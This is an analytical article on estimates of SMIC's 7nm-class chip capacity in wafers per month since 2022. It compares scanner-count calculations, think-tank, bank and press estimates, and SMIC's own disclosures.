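# SMIC's 7nm-class chip capacity: estimates in wafers per month since 2022

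## What is being counted, and why there is no official figure

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China and the main Chinese producer of 7nm-class chips, such as Huawei's Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI accelerators. US export controls restrict China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so SMIC's 7nm-class capacity largely determines how many such chips China can have. SMIC does not publish a figure for this capacity. Outside analysts' estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers per month. The estimates differ partly because the analysts disagree and partly because they count different things.

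### From wafer to chip

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It builds many copies of one circuit side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* describes this as "thousands of process steps" on hundreds of kinds of equipment. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, one per copy. SMIC uses 8-inch (200 mm) wafers for its older processes and 12-inch (300 mm) wafers for its advanced ones. The number of dies per wafer depends on their size. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip measures about 140 mm², so by simple geometry roughly 450 fit on a 300 mm wafer.

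A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as "14nm" and "7nm" once referred to a length on the chip, but they no longer do. In SMIC's newest 7nm-class process, for example, the closest wires are 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. Analysts instead classify a process by how densely it packs transistors.

Lithography is the main limit on that density. A scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines then carve the pattern into the wafer. The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but SMIC cannot buy them. It relies on immersion scanners, which use deep-ultraviolet light and a film of water. These print lines about 80 nm apart at best in a single exposure, so SMIC needs several passes for its finest layers. One method is to print and etch half the lines, then print the other half in the gaps. Another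 is to print coarse ridges, coat their sides and remove the ridges, leaving two thin walls per ridge and halving the spacing. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer that the transistor fins of a Kirin 9030 were made this way, starting with ridges 128 nm apart and ending with a grid of about 32 nm. Further masks trim the lines to shape.

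A scanner can make only a limited number of exposures a day, and each additional mask requires another pass through it. A factory that switches to a finer process, which needs more masks, can therefore produce fewer wafers per month with the same machines.

### N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC's 7nm-class processes carry names that count upwards from its 14nm process.

N+1 became publicly known through a bitcoin-mining chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, from July 2022, the chip's designer, MinerVa, dated production to July 2021. TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, bought the chip on the open market and took it apart. According to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, the firm classed the process as 7nm because of the dimensions of its standard cells, the small repeating blocks from which designers assemble logic. TechInsights also found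 looser spacing of fins, gates and wires than in some rival processes. Clarke objected that the openly available documents left out a key measurement, the spacing of the first main metal layer. The process's name is also inconsistent across sources. SemiAnalysis called it N+2 in 2022, but TechInsights and SemiAnalysis's own 2026 teardown call it N+1.

N+2 chips became publicly available in August 2023, when Huawei began selling a phone with the Kirin 9000S. Its successors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, also use N+2.

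SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 cells at 228 nm high, compared with 252 nm on N+2, and a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly above the 107.7 million they found for N6, an evolved 7nm process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. These measurements fit the 7nm-class label better than the 5nm-class label some analysts use, and Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7nm process.

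A teardown is strong evidence of how a chip was made. It gives dimensions, die area and often a date. One of the memory packages in the Kirin 9030 phones, for example, is stamped week 45 of 2025. But a teardown gives almost no evidence of how many chips were made. MinerVa's die measures 19.3 mm², so about 3,500 fit on a wafer, and each mining machine holds 360 of them. If every die worked, a hundred wafers would equip nearly a thousand machines. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that SMIC had started "mass production", but a chip bought on the open market could equally have come from a run of a few hundred wafers.

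The process will not always identify the factory either. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. In future, an N+2 die could come from a Hua Hong line, which should not be counted in SMIC's capacity.

### Four numbers from one factory

Reports on SMIC use "capacity" and "production" to mean at least four different quantities. To illustrate, an imaginary factory makes one chip design at a steady pace, with 100 dies on each wafer.

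| Quantity | What determines it | Imaginary factory, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Installed lithography capacity | How many wafers the scanners could expose if they never had to wait | 40,000 wafers |
| Capacity of the complete line | The slowest group of tools, here the etching machines | 30,000 wafers |
| Wafers started | Orders, maintenance, spare parts | 24,000 wafers |
| Good dies produced | Finished wafers × dies per wafer × yield, here 50% | 1.2 million dies, or 12,000 wafers' worth |

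For the same factory, an analyst who counts scanners will truthfully say 40,000 wafers per month, someone who knows the whole line will say 30,000, and a supplier of blank wafers will say 24,000. An analyst who works backwards from finished products and forgets about yield will say 12,000. The highest number is more than three times the lowest, yet the only mistake is the last analyst's failure to account for yield.

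Output, the number of wafers finished, also differs from the number started. An advanced wafer spends months in the factory, so a growing plant finishes fewer wafers each month than it starts. Estimates also depend on the date they refer to. If a line grows evenly from 10,000 to 30,000 wafers per month over a year, one writer can give the year-end figure of 30,000 and another the average of 20,000.

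Yield, the share of dies that work as required, needs a little more care because it depends on the die as well as the factory. In the simplest standard model, flaws fall on the wafer at random and any one of them kills the die it lands on. The expected yield is then

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Suppose D is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. A die the size of MinerVa's would yield 96%, one the size of the Kirin 9030 would yield 76%, and a 600 mm² die, about the size of a large AI processor, would yield 30%. So the mining chip told outsiders very little about whether SMIC could make large AI dies economically. TechInsights also reckoned, in Clarke's account, that mining chips are less sensitive than most to variations in the process. "As required" leaves room for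 choice as well, since a company that sells chips with a few faulty cores switched off will count more good dies from the same wafer.

### What SMIC discloses

The closest thing to an official figure is more than five years old. In a March 2021 letter, printed in the 2020 annual report, SMIC's chairman told shareholders that the company had reached its target of "15,000 wafers installed FinFET capacity". FinFET is the fin-shaped transistor design that SMIC uses at 14nm and below. The letter gives neither a period nor a wafer size for the figure. The chairman probably meant 12-inch wafers per month, since SMIC makes FinFET chips on wafers of that size. However, the report counts wafers in 8-inch equivalents unless it specifies otherwise, with one 12-inch wafer counting as 2.25, and on that basis the figure would equal about 6,700 12-inch wafers. On either reading, it includes both 14nm and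 anything finer. The letter adds that SMIC's second FinFET generation had only reached risk production, the stage at which a foundry is still raising yield and adding capacity.

SMIC used to break down its revenue by node, but never finely enough to isolate 7nm. In its results for the third quarter of 2021, SMIC (2021) attributed 18.2% of wafer revenue, or about $240 million, to "FinFET/28 nm", a category that also included 28nm, a much older and simpler process. SMIC's *年報 二零二一年* (2022), the annual report for 2021, uses the same style of breakdown.

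SMIC stopped breaking down wafer revenue by node in its results for the first quarter of 2022, released on 12 May. It split the revenue by wafer size instead, with 33.5% from 8-inch wafers and 66.5% from 12-inch (SMIC, 2022). On the next day's call with investors, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that the new split suited a company in which one factory runs several nodes and applications, and that the 12-inch category covers everything from 90nm to FinFET (Alpha Spread, *Earnings Call Transcript*). Gizchina's *Global smartphone sales will drop by at least 200 million units* also reports that he called wafer statistics by node difficult to compile and of little practical use.

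This explanation is plausible, but SMIC had published a node table for years, and it does not account for the timing of the change, which came about ten months after MinerVa's start of production and two months before TechInsights' findings became widely known. In July 2022, SemiAnalysis guessed that SMIC kept quiet about 7nm for fear of "blowback", but no document confirms that motive.

SMIC's description of its own business has grown vaguer since 2022. In its May 2022 results announcement, SMIC said it offered processes from 0.35 micron "to 14 nanometer", although the mining chip had by then been in production for most of a year. In another results announcement, which lists four 12-inch factories rather than the three listed in May 2022, the range ends at "FinFET". The equivalent sentence in SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), from August 2026, mentions 8-inch and 12-inch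 wafers but no node.

That leaves company-wide totals, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives for the third quarter of 2026 in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Revenue was $3.19 billion, monthly capacity was 1.1168 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers, and utilization was 97.3%, up from 93.7% a quarter earlier. 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue. By application, consumer electronics accounted for 40.6%, industrial and automotive chips for 19.3%, computers and tablets for 18.3%, smartphones for 14.3%, and connected and wearable devices for 7.5%. These five shares add up to 100%, and none is for data centres or AI accelerators. Any revenue from Ascend wafers must therefore be counted in one of the five categories, but it is unclear from the labels which one.

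Management's remarks about AI are not much help in estimating 7nm-class capacity either. Zhao credited the quarter's better-than-expected revenue to AI-related demand, but Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that the products he named were BCD chips, a power-management type, along with specialty memory and controllers. Foundries generally make such chips on older processes.

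SMIC's overall utilization of 97.3% does not show that its 7nm lines are nearly full, because outside analysts' estimates make those lines a small share of its capacity. If SMIC's total includes them and counts each of their wafers as 2.25 8-inch wafers, like any other 12-inch wafer, the total is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers per month. The analysts' estimates of 7nm-class capacity, which range from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, would be 4% to 10% of that.

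SMIC defines utilization as wafers out divided by estimated capacity, so a figure of 97.3% means that capacity for about 13,400 12-inch wafers per month is idle somewhere in the company. A 7nm line with a capacity of 20,000 wafers per month could be finishing as few as about 6,600 (33% utilization) if all the idle capacity were on that line, or the full 20,000 if none were. For a line of 50,000, the minimum would be about 36,600, or 73%. These minimums are uncertain because the capacity figure is SMIC's own estimate, and output exceeded that estimate in the first quarter of 2022, when the company reported utilization of 100.4%. Yield does not affect utilization, because a finished wafer counts the same whether all of its dies work or none do.

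## The case for 45,000 to 50,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025

The higher estimates of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity began with a count of scanners. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei put the Kirin 9000S on sale, the SemiAnalysis article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) argued that SMIC would have enough of them to make 7nm chips in bulk. A think tank, an investment bank and SemiAnalysis have since forecast a capacity of 45,000 to 50,000 wafers per month for the end of 2025.

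### Counting scanners

Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 immersion scanners, all in place by the end of June 2024, and that production would take a few more quarters to build up.

The next input is scanner speed. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies SMIC's most advanced scanners, claims 330 exposures an hour for its NXT:1980Fi model, with each exposure printing one mask's pattern across one wafer. Patel and colleagues halved this to about 165 because they thought ASML's figure was based on a low dose, meaning little light per exposure, and because they assumed that SMIC's scanners were an older model.

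Last comes the number of exposures per wafer. SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography layers. Only about 40 are critical, and older machines could print some of the others, but Patel and colleagues assumed that 60 would go through the 15 scanners. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the scanners could then process

15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 29,700 wafers.

This is very close to the article's figure of 30,000 wafers per month. The article calls this "actual production", but the calculation assumes that every scanner exposes wafers every hour of the month. Scanners stop for maintenance and repairs, and they wait when earlier steps run late. If they worked 85% of the time, a value chosen only for illustration, the result would fall to about 25,200 wafers per month.

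Other inputs also move the answer a good deal. Each row below assumes 15 scanners.

| Exposures per scanner per hour | Exposures per wafer | Share of time working | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 60 | 100% | 29,700 |
| 165 | 60 | 85% | 25,200 |
| 165 | 40 | 85% | 37,900 |
| 231 | 50 | 100% | 50,000 |
| 272 | 50 | 85% | 50,000 |

The 40-exposure row assumes that only the critical layers go through the new scanners. The two 50,000 rows show what the same factory would need to reach the output rumoured in China at the time. Patel and colleagues at first thought that number too high, but they noted that SMIC could reach it if it cut the exposures to 50 and used doses closer to ASML's. The required speed is 70% of ASML's claimed 330 wafers an hour, or 82% if the scanners work 85% of the time, which is demanding but not absurd for a fleet of older models.

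The number of scanners is the least certain input, because it is based on hearsay about a factory that SMIC was still equipping. On the article's assumptions, each scanner can process 1,980 wafers per month, so a miscount of five would change the result by about 10,000. SMIC also had other scanners it could use. The article estimated that the company had well over 30 advanced ASML immersion scanners, shared across all its processes, with more on order. At 165 exposures an hour, 60 exposures per wafer and 85% working time, SMIC would need about 30 scanners to process 50,000 wafers per month.

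These calculations are all for N+2. N+3 very probably needs more exposures, so each scanner would process fewer wafers. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the wires in N+3's tightest metal layer are 19% closer together than on N+2. That is too close for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning, which adds masks. If the total rose from 60 exposures to 70, for example, the same machines would produce about 25,500 wafers instead of the original 29,700. The change affects AI chips as well as phones, since the research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 also uses N+3. Estimates based on N+2 will therefore overstate the same scanners' output as N+3 takes a larger share of production.

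### CSIS and the tools from other factories

The 2023 article argued that SMIC could buy the other equipment it needed. It said toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were "selling basically every tool they offer to China" because most etching, deposition and measuring machines for 7nm also suit 28nm. SMIC could order these machines for its older lines and use them on its newer ones.

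Eighteen months later, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave a very different account. Gregory Allen wrote the report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and relied heavily on unnamed industry and government sources. In December 2024, industry sources told him that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 FinFET wafers per month across two Shanghai factories, SN1, which focuses on 14nm, and SN2, which focuses on 7nm and 5nm. SMIC had reportedly acquired the scanners before Dutch export controls took effect in mid-2023.

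CSIS put SMIC's 7nm production at only 20,000 wafers per month. SMIC lacked enough American tools for etching, deposition (laying down thin films), and inspection and metrology (finding flaws and measuring features). The shortage of inspection and metrology tools also held back yield, which CSIS put at about 20% for Ascend dies.

If SN2 had half of the scanner capacity, it could expose about 42,500 wafers per month, so making 20,000 would use less than half of that. CSIS's account also counts against the 2023 forecast, in which Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could very easily reach 30,000 wafers per month in a factory whose last scanners would arrive by mid-2024. If CSIS's sources were right, SMIC was still a third short of that in early 2025 for reasons other than lithography.

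SMIC found the missing tools inside China. The United States bans sales of some equipment to all of China but restricts other types only for certain users and uses. Two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, could therefore buy machines that SMIC's advanced factory could not. They told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and they denied any affiliation with Huawei. One source described their approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". Neither had enough customers to use all its equipment, and some was never used.

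According to CSIS's sources, Huawei then moved stockpiled American tools from SiEn, Pensun and its own factory in Dongguan to SN2. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. The sources were "under the impression" that all the desired equipment was running at SN2 or on site awaiting installation. They said SMIC's target was now 50,000 7nm wafers per month by the end of 2025.

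A target of 50,000 is 7,500 more than the 42,500 implied for SN2. CSIS derived the lower number from SMIC's public statements that the two factories would have a combined maximum of 85,000 and divide production evenly. With the etching and measuring tools in place, CSIS expected the size of the factory to become the new limit, so the transfer does not by itself explain the higher target. CSIS suggests that SN1 might also start making 7nm chips, or that SMIC might have found a way to fit more production into SN2. If SN1's scanners were already busy, each additional 7nm wafer made there would displace more than one 14nm wafer.

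The 85,000 figure may not be an independent estimate of what the scanners could handle. CSIS's report gives it both as the sources' figure for the scanners' capacity and as the maximum SMIC had publicly stated for the two factories. Theumbers may match because SMIC bought as many scanners as its plan required, but a source who knew the plan could also have repeated its number without counting any machines.

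### Jefferies and SemiAnalysis in 2025

By mid-2025 the investment bank Jefferies had reached nearly the same figure. Combs, in *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*, quotes its forecast that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers per month of "advanced node capacity" that year, in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The quoted passages don't include a scanner count or a breakdown by factory, and they don't define "advanced node", so the total could include 14nm. Jefferies also places the capacity in three cities, whereas CSIS had described SN2 in Shanghai as the only factory in China with an active 7nm logic line.

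Jefferies also said that since the start of 2025 Beijing had inventoried chipmaking tools bought in recent years and moved some of them to the companies best placed to use them. This closely resembles the transfer to SN2. Jefferies may have learned of it independently or may have relied on CSIS's report, published about three months earlier.

In July 2025, China Daily (2025) cited the same Jefferies report but described its capacity forecast as "production reaching nearly 50,000 microchip wafers per month this year".

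SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimates SMIC's total capacity for 7nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These figures exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself. SemiAnalysis calls the estimate "conservative", but the free part of the article doesn't show how it was derived, and the rest is behind a paywall. SemiAnalysis had also described its 2023 assumptions as conservative, and they produced a figure 50% higher than the output CSIS later reported.

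The free part does explain how SMIC could have overcome a shortage of tools. New US controls on chipmaking equipment routinely exempt Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments have their own export rules. Those governments often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies order years' worth of machines in the meantime. Restricted tools can also reach China through a third country. ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which can print 7nm-class chips, remain legal for some SMIC factories. This makes a large expansion plausible, but it does not show how many of these machines are in SMIC's 7nm lines.

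The 2023 method offers a rough check on the newer figures. If each scanner makes 165 exposures an hour and runs 85% of the time, and each wafer needs 60 exposures, SMIC would need about 27 scanners for 45,000 wafers per month, 36 for 60,000 and 48 for 80,000. SemiAnalysis described a fleet of more than 27 scanners in 2023, although that fleet also served older processes. SMIC could therefore have enough scanners for 45,000 wafers per month. To reach 60,000 or 80,000, it would need to buy more scanners or use faster ones, especially as production moves to N+3.

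### From a target to working capacity

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. A figure of 50,000 was already rumoured in China in 2023, CSIS's report gave it as SMIC's target, and a few months later Jefferies forecast nearly the same number. All three could come from a single SMIC plan. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 is more likely to be independent, and it was published only four months before the date it describes, but without its derivation outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on the same sources.

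A scanner count can show that SMIC could expose 45,000 or 50,000 wafers per month, but not that its other tools could keep up. CSIS's sources believed that the transferred equipment would remove the bottleneck in American tools at SN2, but some of it may still not have been installed in March 2025. To go from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers per month in the remaining nine months, SMIC would have had to add more than 3,000 wafers of monthly capacity every month.

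Growth on this scale seems to have been possible, judging by SMIC's company-wide figures. Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* reports that total monthly capacity rose 3.5% in the last quarter of 2025, to 1.06 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers. The increase was about 36,000, or 16,000 in 12-inch wafers. If SMIC counts its 7nm lines in the total, 30,000 additional 7nm wafers would add 67,500 to it, nearly half of a year's growth at that pace. Newswav also reports that equipment SMIC had already acquired might not become full production capacity in 2026. This concerns the whole company, but it is a reason not to count purchased tools as working capacity.

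A low count of Huawei's finished Ascend AI chips would not show that SMIC's wafer capacity is low, because memory may be limiting production. In the September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues expected the bottleneck for Ascend chips to shift by the end of the year from SMIC to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory packaged beside an AI chip's logic dies. Epoch AI also finds that memory limits Huawei's output in 2026.

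Other Chinese chip designers still seem to be short of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), a commentary from July, describes SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. A shortage fits somewhat poorly with SMIC being on its way to 60,000 wafers per month, but it does not refute that estimate. Demand may have grown even faster than capacity. CSIS's sources also thought Huawei had enough influence over SMIC to limit what its rivals received, which could leave them short even if Huawei had enough wafers.

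Allen gives no figure for wafers per month when he discusses SMIC in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony of December 2025, although the deadline for the 50,000 target fell that month. He does say that SMIC has been "stuck" at 7nm for years. SemiAnalysis's teardown of June 2026 examines N+3 in detail, but its free part does not update the capacity estimate. In February 2026, Tom's Hardware still cited a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC would approach 50,000 advanced wafer starts per month in 2025, alongside a Nikkei report that put China's current total below 20,000.

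SMIC's reported plans for 2026 also fit poorly with SemiAnalysis's series. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times's sources said in August 2025 that SMIC intended to double its 7nm capacity the following year. SemiAnalysis's figures rise by only a third in 2026, from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers per month. Doubling from 45,000 would give 90,000, more than SemiAnalysis forecasts even for 2027. If SMIC doubled its capacity and ended 2026 at 60,000, it would have started the year at 30,000.

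## The case for 20,000 to 30,000, and the plans to expand

Two newspaper reports suggest that SMIC ended 2025 well short of the 45,000 to 50,000 wafers per month that SemiAnalysis and Jefferies forecast. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported the plan to double capacity. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia put the advanced output of all of China below 20,000 wafers per month. Both papers relied on unnamed sources.

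### The plan to double

The starting point of 30,000 wafers per month is inferred from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 for 2026, which may be wrong. If SMIC instead started from the 20,000 that CSIS's sources reported for early 2025, doubling its capacity would bring it only to 40,000.

The inference also depends on when the doubling starts. If SMIC had 30,000 in December 2025 and meant to double from there, SemiAnalysis's 45,000 for that month is too high by half. But the sources spoke in August, and a straight line from CSIS's 20,000 in March 2025 to SemiAnalysis's 45,000 in December passes through about 34,000 that month. SMIC could have had roughly 30,000 when the sources spoke, 45,000 at the end of the year and 60,000 at the end of 2026, which would make the Financial Times and SemiAnalysis figures consistent.

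The newspaper's sources also described three plants that would serve Huawei. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), one would begin production by the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. At full production, the three together could exceed what SMIC's comparable lines were producing in August 2025. It was unclear who owned them. The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says* notes that Huawei told the Financial Times it had no plans for its own plants.

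These plans roughly match the report's main claim, that China aimed to triple its output of AI processors in 2026. SMIC would double its 2025 capacity, and the Huawei plants would eventually add at least as much as SMIC had in 2025. But the Huawei plants are unlikely to add that much in 2026, because they would have to reach full production within months of opening. Better yields, or a shift of wafers from phone chips to AI chips, could make up some of the shortfall.

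### Nikkei's figure and the national targets

*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei article republished by KrASIA, gives the lowest current figure. Two of Nikkei's sources said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of "relatively advanced chips" and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of them mentioned a further 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

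Neither the republished text nor the Reuters summary in ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* includes the words "per month". The sources almost certainly meant a monthly figure, because an annual output of 20,000 would be fewer than 1,700 wafers a month, less than a tenth of what CSIS's sources had reported for SMIC alone a year earlier.

Even if the figure is monthly, it implies that Chinese output did not grow in 2025, when SMIC reportedly meant to add 30,000 wafers per month. Either Nikkei's sources repeated an old number, or the American tools that Huawei moved to SMIC's Shanghai factory had added little or no output by February 2026.

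Nikkei called it unclear whether China could meet the targets under US export controls, and an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC said "it is hard to reach the sky in one step". To go from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers per month in one to two years, China would have to add between 3,300 and 6,700 wafers of monthly capacity every month.

The 2030 target is even more ambitious. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, estimated world capacity at 7nm and below at 850,000 wafers per month in 2024 and forecast 1.4 million for 2028. An additional 500,000 would equal 36% of that forecast. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects far less. Its model projects that China will produce 410,000 advanced wafers a month by 2035, with SMIC adding 30,000 to 50,000 of monthly capacity each year from 2026 through 2031, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply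 to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*.

Goldman's model also implies a low starting point. In it, demand grows 17% a year to 619,000 wafers a month in 2035, and supply falls 92% short of demand in 2025. If that growth rate covers the whole decade, demand in 2025 was about 129,000 wafers a month and supply, at 8% of demand, was about 10,000. This reconstruction is rough, and because the model accounts for yield, the 10,000 may count only good wafers. In that case, SMIC could have been processing two or three times as many.

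### What UBS estimated

The investment bank UBS gave a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers per month for 2025, but this may not be an estimate of existing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats it as China's capacity at 28/22nm and below. If that is right, SMIC's 7nm lines must process considerably fewer wafers, as the article points out, and the UBS range supports the low estimates.

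The UBS note quoted in the article puts the "combined capacity expansion of multiple 'advanced' fabs" at 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and at 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. "Expansion" would normally mean the amount added in a year. The note also mentions a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, which can be used to test both readings.

If the ranges are levels, China would have 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and would need to add 90,000 to 110,000 in 2027. If they are yearly additions to a base of 20,000, China would have 50,000 to 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, leaving 20,000 to 60,000 to add in 2027. The second path is much smoother, so UBS was probably describing additions. If so, its note is evidence of rapid growth in China as a whole, though not necessarily at SMIC.

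### Which differences are only definitions

| Source | Wafers per month | Date | Whose lines | Processes | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 20,000 | Early 2025 | SMIC, Shanghai | 7nm | Production |
| Jefferies | Nearly 50,000 | 2025 | SMIC, in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing | "Advanced node" | Capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 | End of 2025 | SMIC | 7nm and below | Capacity, in wafer starts |
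| Nikkei, in KrASIA | Under 20,000 | February 2026 | All of China | "Relatively advanced" | Output |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | 30,000 to 50,000 | 2025 | Several Chinese factories | 28/22nm and below, according to Tom's Hardware | Existing capacity or a year's additions |

CSIS's figure is compatible with all the higher estimates, because SMIC still had nine months to grow. Jefferies's figure may also be closer to the low estimates than it looks. If it includes the 15,000 wafers of mostly 14nm capacity that SMIC's chairman reported in 2021, the 7nm part would be about 35,000.

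The gap between the SemiAnalysis and Nikkei estimates is harder to explain. Nikkei's figure covers all of China and may include processes coarser than 7nm, so SMIC's 7nm output should be even smaller. Nikkei's figure is also the later of the two. Adjusting for any of these differences widens the gap.

Geography does not explain the difference between the estimates either. A source who knew only SMIC's Shanghai factories could easily miss production elsewhere, but Nikkei knew about Beijing when it published a national total below 20,000. Three people told Nikkei that SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, had served as the top technical adviser for repeating the Shanghai approach in Beijing.

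The remaining explanation is the difference between capacity and output, which could account for a large part of the gap but probably not all of it. Newswav gives SMIC's utilization for the last quarter of 2025 as 95.7%. On a total capacity of 1.06 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, that left idle capacity for about 20,000 12-inch wafers a month. If all of it was on the 7nm lines, which would require every other SMIC line to be full, a 7nm capacity of 45,000 wafers a month would still have produced about 25,000.

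This calculation assumes that SMIC includes its 7nm lines in the company total and counts new tools as soon as it installs them. If it instead counts them only once a line is ready for production, it could have had tools for 45,000 wafers per month in place while producing fewer than 20,000, and SemiAnalysis and Nikkei could both be right.

Production delays explain less of the gap. If capacity grew evenly from 20,000 in March to 45,000 in December and each wafer took three months, the wafers finished in February 2026 would have been started in November, when capacity was already about 42,000. Yield could explain the whole gap, since 45,000 wafers at a 40% yield contain as many good dies as 18,000 wafers at a 100% yield. But foundries normally count finished wafers regardless of yield, and nothing in Nikkei's article suggests that its sources did otherwise.

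### Whether SMIC could have expanded on schedule

SMIC's total capacity growth limits how much 7nm capacity it could have added, unless it converted older lines. TrendForce reports that the company's monthly capacity rose by about 111,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, or roughly 49,000 12-inch wafers. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's other co-chief executive, forecast that it would rise by around 40,000 12-inch wafers in 2026. The table compares possible 7nm expansions with these totals.

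| Year | 7nm capacity, start to end of year | Wafers per month added | Share of SMIC's total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 2025 | 20,000 to 45,000 | 25,000 | 51% |
| 2025 | 20,000 to 50,000 | 30,000 | 61% |
| 2026 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 2026 | 30,000 to 60,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2026 | 45,000 to 60,000 | 15,000 | 38% |
| 2026 | 45,000 to 90,000 | 45,000 | 113% |

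SMIC had room for any of the 2025 expansions, but to reach 45,000 wafers per month it would have had to devote half of that year's growth to 7nm while also adding capacity for older processes. TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) names SMIC and Hua Hong as the leaders of China's 300 mm expansion that year, but its public summary gives no figure for 7nm.

Doubling from 45,000 wafers per month during 2026 would add more capacity than SMIC has forecast. Either SMIC began the year with less, or its plan was to double from an earlier, lower level. SMIC could, however, stay within the forecast by converting 14nm lines to 7nm, which adds 7nm capacity without raising the company's total. The total would probably fall, since 7nm wafers need more exposures.

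The shares may also be too low. AnySilicon, a trade site, describes SMIC's unit as "standard logic" 8-inch equivalents. If SMIC gives complex wafers extra weight, each 7nm wafer counts as more than 2.25 units.

### What SMIC added in 2026

By the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's total capacity across all processes had reached 1.1168 million 8-inch equivalents a month, about 25,700 12-inch wafers a month more than at the end of 2025. AnySilicon reports that management put the second quarter's increase at about 8,000. To meet Zhao's forecast, SMIC would have to add about 14,000 in the last quarter, well above its pace so far. Doubling 7nm capacity from 30,000 would require a larger increase than SMIC achieved across all processes in those nine months.

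Zhao warned in February that tools SMIC had already bought might not become working capacity in 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes him as explaining that SMIC had bought some key equipment early and might not yet have the supporting equipment. He did not say which processes the tools were for, but CSIS's sources had described a similar mismatch at SMIC's 7nm factory. Such a delay would explain how SMIC could buy enough machines for 45,000 or 50,000 wafers a month and still not reach that capacity on time.

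In the public summary of *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), TechInsights says that a Chinese push for self-sufficiency "could involve" SMIC doubling its wafer capacity. This describes a possible strategy and isn't evidence that a doubling was under way.

### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants

China will soon have a second 7nm producer besides SMIC. Huali, the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, is preparing a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, which has until now made 22nm and 28nm chips. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report from March, says that Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers per month by the end of the year. Huawei was helping with the process, and the Chinese chip designer Biren was using the line for a prototype.

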